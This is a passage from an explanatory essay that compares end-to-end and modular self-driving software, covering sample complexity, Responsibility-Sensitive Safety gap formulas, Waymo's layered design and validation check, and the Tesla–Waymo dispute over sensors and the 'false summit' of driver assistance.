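Networks such as UniAD train on labels for vehicles and lanes as well as on the driver's path, which should reduce the number of examples they need. The closest theory is about text-generating models that reach an answer by repeating one learned step many times. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of steps when training supervises every step, but can grow in proportion to it when training supervises only the final answer. According to *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), learning from final answers is also computationally hard for some simple models, even though learning each step is easy.

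Supervising steps isn't always an advantage. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the single step is hard to learn but the complete task needs no examples. Driving may have milder versions of this, since a car that must avoid anything solid on the road doesn't need to tell a sofa from a mattress. None of these results is about driving, where the stages differ from one another, so they are only suggestive.

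Pretraining on other images can also reduce the number of driving examples a network needs. But neither pretraining nor extra outputs makes the finished car easier to test. Engineers can multiply the parts' miss rates to estimate the crash rate only if a crash requires every part to fail. UniAD's planner uses both the tracker's output and the grid of features, so it may brake for a car that the tracker missed or hit one that the tracker found. The tracker's miss rate therefore doesn't limit the collision rate. All the outputs also depend on the same image features, so one fault can spoil several of them at once.

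A company with a large fleet can try to collect the billions of examples instead. Tesla's customers drive millions of hours a day, but at Level 2 the driver prevents many of the failures that engineers need to count. Retraining also produces a new network, so strictly speaking the count starts again. Lambert writes in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) that Tesla's updates often improve the system overall but make some things worse. In a modular system, engineers can replace the vehicle detector and keep their test results for the lane detector, although they still have to check how the planner handles the new detector's mistakes.

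### What interfaces lose

The NVIDIA engineers' main argument for a single network was that hand-designed interfaces between modules, such as lists of boxes around detected objects, discard information. Modular systems also need hand-written rules for every rare situation. A network trained directly on driving can improve with more recordings and no new rules.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's early collection of specialized modules as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. Waymo now prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant.

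However, stages can exchange learned features instead of boxes, and training can adjust all the stages together. The interface argument is therefore a good objection to connecting stages only through boxes, but not to having stages. With one network, some of the work of writing rules becomes the work of choosing training clips, as when Tesla had to find examples of drivers who stop completely at stop signs.

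A single network also makes faults harder to locate. If a modular car hits a trailer, engineers can check whether the perception stage detected it. In a single network, every other readable output may be correct and the planned path still wrong. Engineers usually respond by adding clips and retraining, which may change how the car behaves in other situations. Faults in modular systems can be nearly as hard to locate, though. In Chen and colleagues' design with separate mapping and driving networks, the maps looked good on recorded data but caused the driving network to make errors.

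### Rules that can check any planner

Engineers can also let a learned planner propose a path and use written rules to decide whether the car may follow it. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and their colleague Shaked Shammah proposed such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called the approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns principles such as "don't hit the car in front" into formulas. The smallest safe gap behind another car is

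$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car may accelerate by up to *a* during that time and then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder. The front car never brakes harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>. If these assumptions hold, a car that keeps the gap and brakes in time when it shrinks can't run into the car ahead.

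If both cars are traveling at 25 m/s, the reaction time is half a second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> is 4 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> is 8 m/s², then the safe gap is 58 meters. The formula needs only positions and speeds, so it works equally well for a hand-written planner and a neural network.

The guarantee depends on values that people choose. If the rear car must brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 30 meters. With cautious values, other drivers constantly cut in front of the car, while bolder values weaken the guarantee. RSS makes this choice visible, unlike a set of selected clips.

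The formula also works only for vehicles that the car has detected. In some of the crashes in NHTSA's visibility investigation of Tesla, a distance rule that relied on the car's own detections would not have worked, because the car had detected nothing to measure the distance to. A check also doesn't protect against hazards missing from its formulas. For example, UniAD's hand-written correction steered plans away from other road users but caused more plans to go over the edge of the road.

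### Waymo's combination

Waymo's current design takes something from both sides. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its software works in four steps:

1. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It outputs a list of objects and a set of learned features.
2. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this model can signal that the car should take another route.
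3. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do, map the road and generate trajectories for the car.
4. A separate validation layer checks the trajectories before the car follows them.

The learned parts of Waymo's network exchange features, and training can adjust all of them together. The network also outputs readable descriptions of objects and lanes, which Waymo uses for an onboard check, for simulation and for scoring the car's driving. Waymo first trains models that are too large for a car, then trains smaller ones to copy them.

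In *10 AI Lessons*, Waymo says that the validation layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Unlike RSS, the layer isn't a set of formulas. Waymo says it is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Waymo also calls the layer independent, but the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for checking them. If the shared encoder misses a pedestrian, both the decoder and the validation layer may miss her. Waymo has not published how often the two fail together, which is the *c* of the 2016 argument.

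In December 2025, the same month it published this description, Waymo announced the recall over cars that had passed stopped school buses. Traffic law requires cars to stop for these buses, so a separate check doesn't necessarily cover every law or recognize every situation.

By Waymo's account, its training has also moved far from copying people. The company says it once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving but now has far more driverless miles than recorded manual ones. Another model, the Critic, flags poor driving on driverless trips, and Waymo then generates better alternatives and trains on them. This is close to DAgger because the corrections apply to situations the car reached by itself, but software replaces the human expert. Waymo also uses reinforcement learning in simulation.

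### The camps in 2026

In late August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, explained the company's position in *10 AI Lessons* and in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation, but he gave no figures. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants others to adopt would also favor the company with the longest record.

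Axios describes Tesla, Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as developers of single networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Wayve calls this approach AV2.0. Its main argument is that a network with no parts designed for a particular city should adapt to new cities and to other manufacturers' cars, and its test drives in four countries give that some support.

Waymo's warning about black boxes applies to networks with nothing readable between the image and the steering. Tesla's network, as Ashok Elluswamy described it in June, has readable outputs, so the two designs are more alike than the companies' slogans suggest. The clearest remaining difference in their published accounts is that Waymo emphasizes a separate system that can overrule the network. Huawei's safety network has a similar purpose, so the idea isn't limited to companies with Waymo's sensors or history.

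### The "false summit"

Waymo writes in its post, "Simply improving a driver-assist system (L2) for full autonomy is a false summit." The company argues that a driving system matures only when it alone is responsible for the driving, because human supervisors and simulators shield it from some situations it would otherwise face. The post doesn't name Tesla, but Lambert and other journalists read it as an attack on Tesla's strategy.

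The argument is worth taking seriously because when a supervising driver takes over, the recording shows how the person recovered, not where the software would have taken the car. The data therefore lack the situations that follow the software's worst mistakes, which is another case of covariate shift. Because a Level 2 system can hand difficult moments to its driver, customers' cars also provide few examples of the software finding a safe place to stop by itself. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* makes the related point that a car's performance with a safety driver doesn't necessarily predict its performance without one.

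But Waymo's argument doesn't rule out starting with driver assistance and adding driverless experience later. Waymo started with manual driving data and safety drivers. Tesla, while improving its Level 2 system, now also runs driverless taxis within set areas, and by October it had driven nearly two million miles unsupervised, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026).

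Tesla's case rests on such mileage and on its plans. In July, Elluswamy told investors that the first 380,000 unsupervised miles supported the case for driving with cameras alone, without the extra technology recommended by "so-called experts", according to a press report quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026). In October he said that Tesla saw a clear path to millions of driverless cars. ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports that he gave no timetable or list of markets and conceded that the main obstacles were still technical. He thought the obstacles might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027.

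Tesla expects customers' cars to start joining the taxi service in about the second quarter of 2027, after it adapts them to the service's areas and management systems. This would be a much better test of the "false summit" claim than the Cybercab, because these cars were sold for supervised driving. If they can carry passengers without a driver and crash no more often than people do, the strongest form of Waymo's claim will be wrong. A delay would be weaker evidence in Waymo's favor, since regulators or business decisions could also cause one.

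The most detailed rebuttal came from Pierre Ferragu, a financial analyst who recommends Tesla's shares. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock’s 3-Week Rally Faces A Test*, he accused Waymo of citing 200 million miles as proof that it needs several kinds of sensors while denying that statistics can establish trust in a black box. He is right about the sensors, because miles driven with all of them can't show how the same cars would have done with fewer. But citing mileage doesn't contradict Waymo's view of black boxes. Mileage can show that software already on the road is safe, but a company has to judge each new version before it has driven any miles, and an inspectable design helps with that.

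### Three questions in one dispute

Ferragu's objection is about sensors, while the black-box argument is about the structure of the software. People often confuse these two questions with a third, whether the software should learn from human examples or from a reward. The systems in this table combine sensors, software structure and learning method in different ways.

| System | Structure | What it learned from | Input |
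|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet | One network | Human driving, then lane edges marked by people | One camera |
| TransFuser | One network | A rule-following program | Cameras and lidar |
| ChauffeurNet | Separate perception, learned planner | Human driving and penalties | Output of Waymo's perception software |
| RAD | One network | Human driving, then a reward | Cameras |
| DriveZero | Separate perception, learned planner | Self-play | Detected road users and lanes |
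| Tesla's current system | One network with readable outputs | Human driving, with an undisclosed share of reinforcement learning | Cameras, maps, sound and motion readings |
| Waymo's current system | Jointly trained stages and a separate check | Human driving, its own driving and rewards | Cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps |

Tesla and Waymo differ in every column, and also in how long they have operated without a driver, how much their remote staff drive the cars, and where and when the cars run. If Waymo's cars crash less often than Tesla's, any of these could be the reason, and two companies are too few to separate the effects of these differences statistically. Even their use of maps is changing. Elluswamy said in October that Tesla was building its own maps for navigation, according to Teslarati's *Tesla is building its own maps to fix Navigation issues*, though these serve a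 different purpose from Waymo's detailed maps of the road.

Sensors probably matter most in situations such as driving at night. In early October 2026, Tesla extended its Austin service by an hour, to 11 p.m. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), Musk explained that the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as gray kittens on gray asphalt. Cameras depend on contrast and available light, while lidar supplies its own light and measures shape. Waymo's cars run around the clock, and in August its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, showed footage from a dark road in which lidar clearly tracked children and dogs that were hard to see in the camera images. Waymo chose the footage, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

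Elluswamy argued at a conference in January that cars need better interpretation of camera images, not more sensors (New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's need AI not sensors claim* describes the reaction). A week after the change in hours, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" and promoted an update meant to help Tesla's robotaxis detect animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers' as robotaxi rivals clash*). If the update lets Tesla run all night without hitting more animals than other cars do, that will be real evidence for cameras. It will be weak evidence about whether one network is better than several, since a modular system could use the same cameras.

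Experiments that change one thing at a time can show the effect of a single design choice. TransFuser drove better with lidar than without it. In the hardest situations, the policy that Lu and colleagues trained with both imitation and a safety reward failed 38% less often than one trained by closed-loop imitation alone. In the PARA-Drive experiments, several arrangements of the tasks inside a network planned equally well. All three studies used simulators or recorded drives, and none measured crashes on a road. Waymo has presumably made such comparisons with far more data. Thirumalai told Axios that the cars' view of the road was much better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed, but he gave no numbers.
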